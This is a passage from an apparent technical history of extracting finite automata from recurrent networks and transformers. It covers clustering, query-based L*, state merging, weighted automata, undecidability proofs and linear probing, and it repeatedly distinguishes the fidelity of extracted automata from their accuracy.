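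The tests were narrow, since most studies extracted automata that accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s from networks with few hidden units. Jacobsson wondered how many of these networks had only two or three units to make their activations easy to plot. He also found no study that measured fidelity separately from accuracy. Most of the networks were nearly perfect at their tasks, so the two measures hardly differed. The automata that Watrous and Kuhn extracted from faulty networks were probably the closest thing to a test of fidelity.

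Jacobsson wrote that the field had no common direction or well-defined goals. Papers on new methods nearly all cited Giles and colleagues but often not each other, and seldom built on earlier results. The algorithm from 1991 was still the only one in wide use, and nobody had replaced it with anything significantly better. If extraction had succeeded, he argued, it would have been the first tool researchers used whenever they developed a new kind of recurrent network. He advised developers to publish their programs and to work with people who already had networks they wanted to understand.

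The lack of comparisons made the other problems worse, since nobody could tell whether a newer method was an improvement. A large-scale comparison came much later, in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024). Dave, Kifer and colleagues, including Lee Giles, trained 3,600 networks and extracted 18,000 automata by clustering and 3,600 by a query-based method.

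Jacobsson also replied to Kolen. He accepted that the choice of partition can affect the kind of machine an analyst finds, and thought this limit was useful to know. But he argued that researchers who extract finite automata have already decided to describe the network with a finite machine, so they should ask how well that machine approximates the network. His position is reasonable, although it depends on measuring fidelity, which he had found almost nobody did.

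### Learning from the network's answers alone

Jacobsson classed only one method as pedagogical, which Vahed and Omlin (2004) presented in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They objected that clustering methods must limit either the number of clusters or the part of the state space they explore, so the extracted automaton might disagree with the network even on its training strings. Vahed and Omlin therefore ignored the hidden states.

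They used a second-order network and a randomly generated ten-state DFA. They ran the network on every string up to a certain length, labelled each string with the network's output, and gave the labelled strings to an algorithm that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973. The algorithm arranges the strings in a tree with one node for each prefix, then merges two nodes if the labels below them match as far down as the tree goes.

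For a network that has learned "no 000", the node for 1 merges with the node for the empty string, because the network gives the same output for any continuation of either. The node for 0 stays separate, because adding 00 leads to rejection. Like Blair and Pollack's test, the method groups prefixes by the network's later outputs instead of by distance. It can still miss differences that appear only on longer strings. Given all strings of up to 15 1s, it would return the same one-state machine for the drifting network as the coarse grid did.

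Vahed and Omlin reported that their method returned the correct DFA more often than clustering-based methods. According to Jacobsson, theirs was the only paper that had compared different extraction techniques experimentally. The comparison used one language, so it is weak evidence about other languages. It also measured accuracy, by counting correct automata, although the argument for the method was that it would improve fidelity.

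The method's main drawback is the number of strings it requires. Strings of up to 18 symbols are always enough to recover a network that behaves exactly like a ten-state DFA, but with two symbols there are 524,287 such strings. With a vocabulary of thirty words, there are about 22 billion strings of exactly seven words. Later methods needed fewer strings because they let the learner choose which ones to query and used searches for counterexamples.

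### Splitting regions where the machine is uncertain

Jacobsson's own algorithm keeps the hidden states but does not fix the partition in advance. He called it CrySSMEx, for Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of input sequences. At every step, record the hidden state, the input symbol, the output and the next hidden state.
2. Start with the whole state space as one region.
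3. Build a machine with one state per region, and estimate the probability of each transition from the record.
4. In each region, find the input symbol after which the output is most uncertain. If the outputs are all certain, find the symbol after which the next region is most uncertain.
5. Take the hidden states in that region from which the network read that symbol, and label each with the output, or the next region, that followed. Split the region so that hidden states with different labels are in different parts.
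6. Rebuild the machine and merge regions that the record gives no reason to keep apart.
7. Repeat from step 4 until nothing is uncertain, or until the machine reaches a limit set by the analyst.

Let n(i, x) be the number of times the network read symbol x in region i, and n(i, x, y, j) the number of those times it then produced output y and moved to region j. The estimated probability is

p(y, j | i, x) = n(i, x, y, j) / n(i, x)

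and the uncertainty about the output is the entropy

H(Y | i, x) = − Σ_y p(y | i, x) log₂ p(y | i, x)

which is zero when the same output always follows. If the record has no case of x in region i, the algorithm sets all the probabilities for that pair to zero. They then add up to less than one, which is the meaning of "substochastic".

To split a region, the algorithm computes the mean of the hidden states with each label and assigns every point in the region to the nearest mean. If a part still contains more than one label, the algorithm splits it again. It then joins the parts that have the same label, so a single region can consist of several separate areas. The algorithm uses distance only to separate hidden states that the network has already treated differently.

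Missing transitions make merging harder. Suppose regions A and C give different outputs after a 1, and the record doesn't include a 1 read in region B. Nothing distinguishes B from A or from C, but merging all three would lose the difference between A and C. Jacobsson's rule merges two regions only if they are compatible with exactly the same set of regions, so B stays separate.

Jacobsson illustrated the algorithm with a small language from Elman's 1990 paper, in which the words *ba*, *dii* and *guuu* follow one another in random order. A simple recurrent network with two hidden units learned to predict the next letter. It could predict the vowels, but it made no specific prediction when a consonant came next, and he recorded this as a separate output.

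| Round | States in the machine | Uncertainty to resolve next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | output after *i* |
| 1 | 2 | output after *u* |
| 2 | 2 | next state after *u* |
| 3 | 3 | none |

With one region, half the *i*s lead to another *i* and half to a consonant, so the entropy is 1 bit. Two thirds of the *u*s lead to another *u*, which gives about 0.92 bits. The algorithm deals with *i* first because its entropy is higher. In round 2, it makes three regions and merges two of them. The final machine needs three states to track the three *u*s in *guuu*, and the *i*s in *dii* share these states.

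### Nondeterminism and systems with no finite machine

When the same input leads from one region to two others, the network looks nondeterministic, as Kolen had pointed out. Jacobsson's CrySSMEx records the conflicting transitions as probabilities and uses them to decide where to split regions. Watrous and Kuhn had also revised their boundaries when they found a conflict, but CrySSMEx is fully automatic and always returns the same machine for the same record.

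This only partly answers Kolen. A finite record of a deterministic network almost always fits some deterministic machine, since in the worst case every recorded hidden state can have its own region. A deterministic machine is therefore good evidence only if it is much smaller than the record. For Kolen's doubling map, the splitting would continue until the data ran out.

Jacobsson tested a similar system, the quadratic map

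s(t+1) = a s(t) (1 − s(t))

After letting the system settle, he recorded only whether s rose, fell or stayed the same at each of 100,000 steps. With a = 3.5, the system repeats a cycle of four values that alternately rise and fall, and the machine needed two states. With a = 3.839, it repeats a cycle of three values, and the machine needed three states.

The algorithm found no deterministic machine for six values of a, from 3.7 to 4.0, at which the map is chaotic. Jacobsson stopped each run after 20 rounds, except at a = 4.0, where the computer ran out of memory after 15. He then started each machine in the right state and counted how many outputs it predicted correctly before its first error. Machines from later rounds generally predicted more outputs, but their number of states grew exponentially, as did the number of states per correctly predicted output. This agrees with Kolen's argument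 that a much finer partition makes only a few more symbols predictable. The unfinished machines were still useful for short predictions, and their probabilities showed where the predictions were uncertain.

Jacobsson also tried the non-regular language aⁿbⁿ (n *a*s followed by n *b*s). He used 100 simple recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, that predicted its strings correctly for n up to 10. Given 200 strings of each length, CrySSMEx extracted an eleven-state machine from every network. A regular grid typically needed at least 40 × 40 regions to match the network's behaviour, and its machines had 25 to 70 states.

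With n limited to 10, the language is finite and therefore regular, so these machines do not show how the networks would handle longer strings. When Jacobsson included longer strings, some networks made complicated errors, and their machines seemed to keep growing. With only ten strings of each length, the algorithm sometimes got stuck in a loop where merging undid the previous splits. Jacobsson avoided this by skipping the merge, but the machines then had more than eleven states.

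The number of hidden units was less of an obstacle. CrySSMEx took six rounds to extract a 19-state machine from an untrained network with 1,000 units and small random weights. The machine reproduced every recorded output. Its small size is unsurprising, because old symbols quickly stop affecting the state of a network with small weights. With larger weights, the extracted machines again seemed to grow without limit.

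Jacobsson described the algorithm as parameter-free because the analyst does not set a quantization level or a number of clusters. The analyst still chooses the input sequences and how to divide the outputs into symbols, and Jacobsson acknowledged that several other choices of output were possible for the quadratic map.

### A network that predicts words

In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied CrySSMEx to an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random recurrent weights stay fixed during training. Their network had 1,000 recurrent units, followed by a trained hidden layer of ten units and an output unit for each of 30 words. It learned to predict the next word in sentences where words for women and girls were always subjects and words for men and boys were always objects.

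The test sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys that see girl like woman". Frank had shown that the network could still make grammatical predictions in such sentences, and took this as evidence that it could handle words in new roles. Jacobsson and colleagues recorded the network on 200 of these sentences. They took the output to be the class of the word with the highest activation: noun, singular verb, plural verb, *that* or the end of the sentence.

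They used a version of CrySSMEx that assigns outputs to states instead of transitions and merges regions more freely than before. The looser merging is risky because a region with no recorded transition out of it could cause regions that differ to merge, but it worked on these data.

The first three machines had one, five and seven states. The algorithm continued to round 38, and the plotted sizes reach about 50 states.

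In the five-state machine, the prediction after a noun is almost always *that*, which is grammatical after any noun in these sentences. After *that*, the machine predicts a plural verb 75 per cent of the time and a singular verb 25 per cent, whatever noun came before. The network made no agreement errors on these sentences. The seven-state machine comes closer to the network's behaviour, because *boy* and *man* lead to one state and *boys* and *men* to another, so the verb after *that* agrees with the noun. Later machines matched the network even more closely, but Jacobsson and colleagues found them very difficult to read, and many of their states were based on little data.

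The small machines make the network's success with new roles look less impressive, because a network that always predicts *that* after a noun can be right without distinguishing subjects from objects. The exception was that this network occasionally predicted the end of the sentence after *woman*, although no training sentence had ended with a word for a woman or girl. The simple rule may come partly from recording only the highest output. The machines would have been the same if the network's output for a verb had been almost as high as its output for *that* after subjects but not after objects.

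## 2017 to 2026: extracting automata by queries, state merging and weighted models

By 2017, recurrent networks were widely used for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that fields such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis need to validate a model before relying on it. Most recurrent networks were now long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) or gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn when to keep and when to overwrite parts of the hidden state. These newer networks had hundreds or thousands of hidden values, whereas Omlin and Giles had demonstrated their grid on networks with eight. Several new methods therefore relied more on the network's answers and less on a partition fixed in advance.

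### The Tomita languages again

Wang and colleagues first tested how reliable the older approach was. They trained second-order networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols from each Tomita language, clustered the hidden states with k-means, and kept only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol. For each language, they trained ten networks from random starting states and tried every number of clusters from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as a success if the DFA classified every test string correctly, so they measured accuracy on the target language rather than fidelity to the network.

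The success rate averaged 75 per cent, ranging from 50 per cent for language 3 to 100 per cent for language 1. Wang and colleagues attributed the failures on language 3 to using too few clusters. Their networks were given no strings shorter than three symbols, so the extracted DFA for language 3 had six states instead of five. But only three of the 13 settings had fewer than six clusters, which accounts for less than half of the failures. Language 7 also had a higher success rate than language 3, even though it needed seven states.

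The networks took longest to learn languages 5 and 6. The network for language 5 needed about 800 passes through the data to reach a perfect test score, while those for languages 3 and 4 needed about 40. In languages 5 and 6, changing any single symbol of a member string makes it a non-member, so similar strings often have different labels. The correct DFA for language 3 appeared after ten passes, while the network was still making mistakes, but the one for language 5 appeared only after the network had stopped making them.

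The results for language 4, "no 000", show that an extracted DFA can be accurate without matching the network. After 40 passes, the network was perfect on strings of up to 15 symbols and the extracted DFA was correct. On strings of 200 symbols, the DFA was still always right, but the network was right less than 1 per cent of the time, so the DFA's fidelity to the network was below 1 per cent. (The table of results calls these figures errors, but they only make sense as accuracies.) Nearly every random string of that length contains 000, so the network must have been accepting almost everything.

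Wang and colleagues also presented their experiment as an answer to Kolen, because random starting states had little effect on extraction once there were enough clusters. But Kolen's main argument was about nearby hidden states in a single network that later move apart, and training ten networks from ten starting states doesn't test for that. The language 4 network suggests that nearby states did move apart.

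### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a DFA by querying a teacher. The teacher answers membership queries, about whether a given string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed DFA is correct. If the proposed DFA is incorrect, the teacher must return a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix it has tried and a column for each continuation. Each entry records whether the prefix followed by the continuation belongs to the language. Two prefixes with the same row count as the same state until a new continuation separates them. This applies the textbook definition of equivalent states to a short list of continuations.

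For "no 000", L* starts with the empty prefix and the empty continuation. The empty string, 0 and 1 all belong to the language, so there appears to be one state, and L* proposes a DFA that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample 000. One version of the algorithm then adds every ending of the counterexample as a column. Appending 000 to any prefix gives a rejected string, so the table below omits that column.

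| Prefix | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | C |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | D |
| 1, 01 or 001 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0000 or 0001 | reject | reject | reject | D |

The four different rows are the four states, and the last two lines supply the remaining transitions. L* proposes this DFA and the teacher accepts it. The algorithm has queried 24 different strings, whereas Vahed and Omlin's black-box method of 2004 would need all 127 strings of up to six symbols to be sure of recovering a four-state DFA. The gap widens quickly for larger automata, since L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the total length of the counterexamples (*Active Automata Learning with Advice*, 2025).

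### A recurrent network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy, because the analyst runs the string through the network and reads its answer. Equivalence queries are hard, because nobody can compare the network and the DFA on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore compared the DFA with a second, rough automaton, which they built by dividing up the state space:

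1. Put all hidden states in one region.
2. Build an automaton from the current regions with Omlin and Giles's breadth-first search. Run the proposed DFA alongside it, and record which DFA state goes with each region.
3. If the search reaches a string that the network and the DFA classify differently, return it as a counterexample.
4. If one region goes with two different DFA states, find a continuation that separates those states. Add it to both of the strings that led to the region, and run the network on the results. If the network and the DFA disagree on either one, return that string as a counterexample. If they agree on both, split the region and go back to step 2.
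5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the DFA.

Suppose L* has proposed the correct four-state DFA for "no 000" and there is still only one region. The empty string takes the DFA to state A and the string 0 takes it to state B, but both leave the network in this region. The continuation 00 separates A from B, because the DFA accepts 00 and rejects 000. The network does the same, so the error is in the region, which contains two hidden states that are not equivalent.

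Weiss and colleagues split a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups of points. Each split after the first adds one region, however many hidden units the network has. The first split cuts the space along up to ten units at once so that the search does not end too early.

This procedure avoids much of what Kolen criticized. It separates hidden states only when the network's later answers differ, and the analyst does not choose a quantization level. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the DFA disagree. L* proposes only minimal DFAs, so no state in the result exists only because of where a boundary fell.

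The procedure can still accept a wrong DFA. When there is only one region and the DFA has one state, the search ends after the first symbols without finding a conflict. Weiss and colleagues therefore gave the algorithm one accepted and one rejected string at the start. For the one-unit network that accepts up to 25 1s, the rejected string would need at least 26 symbols. Given such a string, L* would build the full 27-state machine. An analyst who tested only shorter strings would find no rejected string and would get the same one-state machine that a coarse grid produces.

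### Errors behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton from GRU networks for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 networks on random languages with 5 or 10 states and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. Thirty-six extractions finished with a DFA for exactly the target language. Most of the others ran out of time, but their DFAs still agreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of test strings, some of them 1,000 symbols long. One extraction stopped too early, with a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly.

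Extraction with Omlin and Giles's grid did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the networks trained on ten-state languages, even with q = 2. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states, and almost every string of 1,000 symbols needed a transition that they lacked.

Extraction was most revealing for networks that seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within ten seconds, L* had proposed the correct DFA for this language. A method that aimed for accuracy would have stopped there, but the search continued for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepted *aca11*, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. After 400 seconds, L* had produced a 118-state DFA that described the network rather than the language. This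 DFA agreed with the network on every training string and on more than 99.9 per cent of random strings.

Two other networks with perfect scores on 20,000 or more training strings and 2,000 test strings gave similar results.

| Target language | Network | A string it wrongly accepted | Last DFA within 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits 1 to 5 in order | LSTM | `aca11` | 118 states, close to the network |
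| simple lists in square brackets | GRU | `[[,]` | 441 states, close to the network |
| simple email addresses | LSTM | `25.net` | 134 states, poor match |

Of these, the email network is the closest to the case Kolen warned about. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small DFA could represent what it had learned. With their method, the DFA kept growing until time ran out, which was a sign that the network had not learned the intended rule. A coarse grid might have returned a neat automaton anyway. Random sampling for the same 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

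They also trained networks on balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton recognizes. L* produced a series of DFAs that were correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised the depth by one. The depth reached eight in 400 seconds, compared with two or three when random sampling supplied the counterexamples. The GRU network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings, but one of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that it accepted.

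L* assumes that every answer is exactly right. If a network makes scattered errors, the algorithm treats each one as part of the language and adds states to account for it. An automaton that closely matches the network can therefore have so many states that it is hard to read and explains little.

### Merging a tree of prefixes

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoided equivalence queries altogether. They ran a trained network on a modest set of strings and arranged these in a tree with one node for each prefix. Each node stores the network's answer for its prefix and the hidden state at that point. Two nodes merge if

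- the network gives the same answer for both, and
- the cosine of the angle between their hidden states is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number such as 0.01.

The merged node keeps the transitions of both original nodes, which creates loops, so the automaton can classify strings that were not in the tree. The automaton is then minimized in the ordinary way.

The rule makes most sense for a saturated network, whose weights are so large that every activation is almost exactly 1 or −1. With 100 hidden units, two saturated hidden states that differ in one unit have a cosine of 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 therefore merges only states that are the same in every unit. In an unsaturated network, the rule depends on closeness again, so Kolen's first objection applies.

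Merrill and Tsilivis write that the first condition keeps the automaton consistent with the network on the strings in the tree. Their example suggests that this holds only for small κ. With κ = 0.5 on language 2, merging produced an automaton that accepts only the empty string, although the network accepted some longer strings in the tree.

They tested simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units, trained on 100,000 strings, and used 300 strings of ten symbols for each tree. For languages 1 to 6, every extraction gave the correct DFA. For language 7, the automata agreed with the network on an average of 99.62 per cent of test strings, and three of five were fully correct, while a k-means method agreed with the network on only 57 per cent.

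The method needed about 25 strings for language 5, but for language 7 it first produced the smallest correct automaton at 135 strings and sometimes failed to do so even with 500. Merrill and Tsilivis set out to measure fidelity, but all their networks classified the languages perfectly, so fidelity and accuracy were the same. The experiment therefore does not show how the method would perform on a network that makes mistakes.

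Merrill and Tsilivis also found that training a network for longer made extraction easier. A network for language 6 was already perfect after two passes through the data, but after 20 passes the method needed far fewer strings to find the correct DFA. The number of states before minimization also tended to fall. They suggest that continued training increases the weights and merges redundant hidden states. If so, the state space can keep changing after the test score stops improving, as Blair and Pollack saw in their network for language 4.

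A DFA may still be the wrong kind of machine for some networks. Merrill and Tsilivis cite evidence that simple recurrent networks and GRUs behave like finite-state machines, while LSTMs can also count. They suggest extracting an automaton with a counter from an LSTM, since any DFA would only approximate the network.

### Automata that output numbers

A language model gives every string a probability instead of a yes or no. To describe one, the analyst needs a weighted automaton, which outputs numbers. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines it with matrices. An automaton with n states has a starting vector α, an n × n matrix Aₓ for each symbol x, and a final vector β. The output for the string x₁x₂…x_T is

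f(x₁x₂…x_T) = α Aₓ₁ Aₓ₂ … Aₓ_T β

Each symbol therefore selects a matrix that updates a vector, just as in a second-order network, but without the sigmoid function.

For example, a weighted automaton with two states can count the 1s in a string of any length, which no DFA can do. Its vector starts at (1, 0). Reading 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and reading 1 adds the first number to the second, which is the output. After three 1s, the vector is (1, 3). If the weights are probabilities that add up correctly, the result is a probabilistic automaton, which is equivalent to a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits symbols.

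Spectral extraction finds such an automaton from a table of the network's outputs. The rows are prefixes u, the columns are continuations v, and each entry is f(uv), the output for the two joined together. For the counting example, with the empty string, 1 and 11 as both rows and columns, the table is

| | empty | 1 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

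The third row is twice the second minus the first, so only two rows are independent. In general, the smallest weighted automaton has as many states as the full, infinite table has independent rows.

A network's table rarely has such exact relations. The analyst therefore uses singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to write the table H approximately as a product PS with a chosen number of states r. A second table Hₓ records f(uxv), the output when the symbol x comes between prefix and continuation. The matrix for x is then

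Aₓ = P⁺ Hₓ S⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which does the work of an inverse for matrices that are not square.

The method fits the network's own outputs, so it aims at fidelity. As with PCA, the analyst keeps only the directions that account for most of the table, so a distinction that affects only rare strings, whose probabilities are tiny, may disappear. The matrices can also contain negative numbers, which makes them harder to read than a state diagram.

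*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) describes three methods that extend extraction to language models. Ayache and colleagues used the spectral method to extract weighted automata. Weiss and colleagues adapted their query method to deterministic probabilistic automata and answered equivalence queries by sampling, with a guarantee that holds with high probability under a looser definition of equivalence. Okudono and colleagues used regression to answer equivalence queries for weighted automata. The network and the automaton both carry a vector of numbers from step to step, so an analyst can fit a function from one vector to the other and look for strings where the fit fails. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that this technique has no theoretical guarantee. All three methods compare the automaton with the network,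 so they also concern fidelity.

### What no algorithm can decide

Weiss and colleagues had only suspected that exact equivalence queries were intractable. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved the stronger result that, for one class of first-order recurrent language models, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton give all strings the same probability. The networks in this class have a single hidden layer, exact rational weights and activations, and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

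The proof starts from a construction by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, in which a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. A single hidden unit can store a stack of bits as the digits of one number, so the proof requires unlimited precision. Another unit stays at 0 while the machine runs and changes to 1 if it halts.

Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this second unit to the output of a language model with one symbol, *a*, and an end marker. While the unit is 0, the network gives *a* and the end marker a probability of one half each, so a string of n *a*s has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A one-state automaton gives the same probabilities. If the machine halts, the unit changes the network's probabilities, so the network and the automaton are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every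 machine whether it halts, so none can decide equivalence either.

No algorithm can therefore compute a distance between such a network and an automaton, because a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent. Limiting the question to strings up to a given length makes it decidable but still EXP-hard, so the running time can grow exponentially.

A network and an automaton can sometimes be compared approximately if each assigns probabilities that add up to 1. To find out whether any string's two probabilities differ by more than c, the analyst can check strings one by one until the checked strings hold more than 1 − c of the probability in both models. Each remaining string has a probability below c in both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. This works for any computable activation function. But if the analyst limits the length of the strings, the problem is NP-hard,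 and Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this hardness result also applies to LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each weight in two bits.

These results rule out a general method that certifies perfect fidelity for every network in the class, but extraction can still be useful. The undecidable cases are networks built by hand to imitate a Turing machine using unlimited precision, which no real computer has. The proofs concern the worst case and do not show that trained networks are usually hard to compare with automata. They also leave open whether the undecidability extends to sigmoid networks, which most of the early extraction studies used.

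### Transformers and state-space models

Most current language models are transformers, which do not pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position and uses attention to combine information from all the symbols available to it. The older methods rely on the fact that two prefixes giving the same hidden state in a recurrent network also lead to the same later outputs. In a transformer, two prefixes can give the same vector at one position and still lead to different outputs later, because attention can still draw on the earlier symbols.

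Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, worked around this for transformers that classify whole strings. These transformers read a special marker at the start of each string and compute the answer from the marker's final vector. Zhang and colleagues treated this vector as the state that a prefix reaches. They approximated how it changes from one prefix to the next with an automaton whose states are continuous vectors, then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract a DFA. They judged the DFA by its fidelity to the transformer.

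Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these transitions are simulated and do not accurately describe how a transformer processes a string. High agreement would therefore show that the DFA predicts the transformer's answers, but not that the transformer moves through the DFA's states.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested the internal states more directly by training 15 small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states and six visible symbols. The symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, partly or hardly at all. X grouped the activations from one layer into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the known states, and estimated transition probabilities by counting the transitions between clusters on new sequences. The next table gives the average divergence between the estimated and true probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match.

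| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Difference in effect of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the clearest case, the untrained transformers gave nearly the same transitions as the trained ones, a problem Kolen had found with random recurrent networks in 1994. Training made a noticeable difference only in the middle case. The divergences measure accuracy because they compare the clusters with the process that generated the data.

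The last column comes from an experiment that the early cluster studies lacked. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the output changed. The column shows how much larger the change was when the replacement came from a different cluster. In the clearest case the difference was substantial, so the clusters marked something that affected the output. This is better evidence about the network than the transition counts, but it comes only from tiny models with five random seeds per condition. X also knew the correct number of states beforehand, which an analyst of a large language model would not.

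Theory also suggests that an exact automaton may explain little. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that every encoder-decoder transformer with floating-point numbers has an automaton that matches it bit for bit, except for the final step that turns scores into probabilities. But this automaton is no simpler than the network. It takes one step per sub-layer rather than one per symbol, and its transition function contains all the network's arithmetic. Its state stores every bit of a vector, so a vector of 64 numbers with 16 bits each already allows 2¹⁰²⁴ states.

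A regular language may still need an impractically large automaton. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) studies grammars with a limit on nesting depth. Finite automata can represent these grammars, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the depth, whereas a transformer can process successive levels of nesting in successive layers. For example, a DFA for one kind of bracket nested up to ten deep needs only 12 states, because it only has to track the current depth. With two kinds, it must also track which kind is open at each level, which takes 2,048 states.

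State-space models are closer to the older recurrent networks because they carry a state vector from one symbol to the next. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) uses automata as a starting point for training such models, much as Omlin and Giles inserted known rules into their networks. It compares how much data L*, state merging and gradient training each need to learn a known machine. The automata come from the target system rather than a trained network, so the comparison concerns accuracy, not fidelity.

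### Policies and language models as teachers

Extraction also spread from networks that classify strings to policies, which are networks that choose actions. Koul and colleagues applied it to recurrent policies that play video games by inserting discrete bottlenecks into a trained policy. These bottlenecks are small networks that force the observation and the hidden state through units with only a few possible values. The combinations of values that occur become the inputs and states of a finite machine, which can then be minimized.

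Game scores measure how well such a machine plays, which is a form of accuracy. Measuring fidelity would require comparing its actions with those of the original policy in the same situations. The distinction matters because inserting the bottlenecks changes the network, especially if training continues afterward. The machine therefore describes the altered policy, which can earn the same score as the original by different means.

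Language models now also serve as teachers for L*. *CEDAR* (2026) describes a system that learns a DFA for carrying out an instruction in a physical or simulated environment. The system sends membership queries to a language model. Because the answers may be unreliable, it uses a version of active learning that is designed for persistent noise and reconciles inconsistent answers.

The system answers equivalence queries without consulting the language model. It follows the shortest path through the DFA to an accepting state and carries out the actions in the environment. If they do not reach the goal, the sequence becomes a counterexample. Other researchers use known automata to test what a language model has learned about the world, but this system uses the environment to correct the language model's mistakes. Each correction makes the DFA more accurate for the task but less faithful to the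 language model that supplied the answers.

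## 2015 to 2026: probing and mechanistic interpretability

An automaton has to account for everything a network does with a string. Since 2015 many researchers have asked narrower questions, such as whether a hidden state records if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and whether the network uses that record. Some use probing, which means training a small classifier to predict such a property from the hidden states. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, looking for the algorithm a network carries out and the parts of the network that carry out each step. Both groups ran into problems familiar from the 1990s. Their tools can introduce structure that isn't in the network, and the network may not use the structure researchers find.

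### How much descends from automaton extraction

The clearest descendant of the early work on extracting automata is *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), which replaces vectors inside a transformer with the centres of k-means clusters and cites work by Omlin and Giles and by Jacobsson as precedents. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) ask much the same questions about recurrent networks as the early researchers did, but their work does not descend from automata extraction. Their reference list contains Elman's 1990 paper and none of the papers on extracting automata.

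Two other papers draw on the same mathematics as the older work. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which defines the states of a minimal automaton by their possible continuations. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses computational mechanics, the theory behind the epsilon-machines to which Blair and Pollack compared their method. None of these four papers shares an author with the early extraction studies.

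### Linear probes

To probe a network, the analyst freezes its weights, runs sentences through it, and records each hidden state h with a label, such as the part of speech of the current word. The probe learns from some of the sentences and is tested on the rest. A linear probe computes

p = softmax( A h + b )

where A is a table of weights with one row per label, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, the probe amounts to a flat boundary through the state space.

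A linear probe uses labels, so it can find small differences that clustering and PCA miss. Like discriminant analysis, it can also find a direction that separates the labels even though the network never uses that direction.

### Diagnostic classifiers

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues looked for single units with an obvious role in a network that predicted text one character at a time. Some units tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, and others represented the length of the sentence. Hupkes and colleagues tried the same on a 15-unit GRU that had learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions. Two units changed sharply whenever the correct procedure would switch between adding and subtracting, but one of them hardly influenced the predicted answer. Hupkes and colleagues also noted that inspecting units one by one misses information spread over several of them.

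They therefore wrote down two procedures that the network might be following and tested which one its hidden states matched. The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results on a stack. The cumulative procedure keeps one running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. For (8 − (5 − 3)), the two give these values:

| Symbol read | Recursive result | Cumulative result |
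|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| − | 8 | 8 |
| ( | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| − | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ) | 6 | 6 |
| ) | 6 | 6 |

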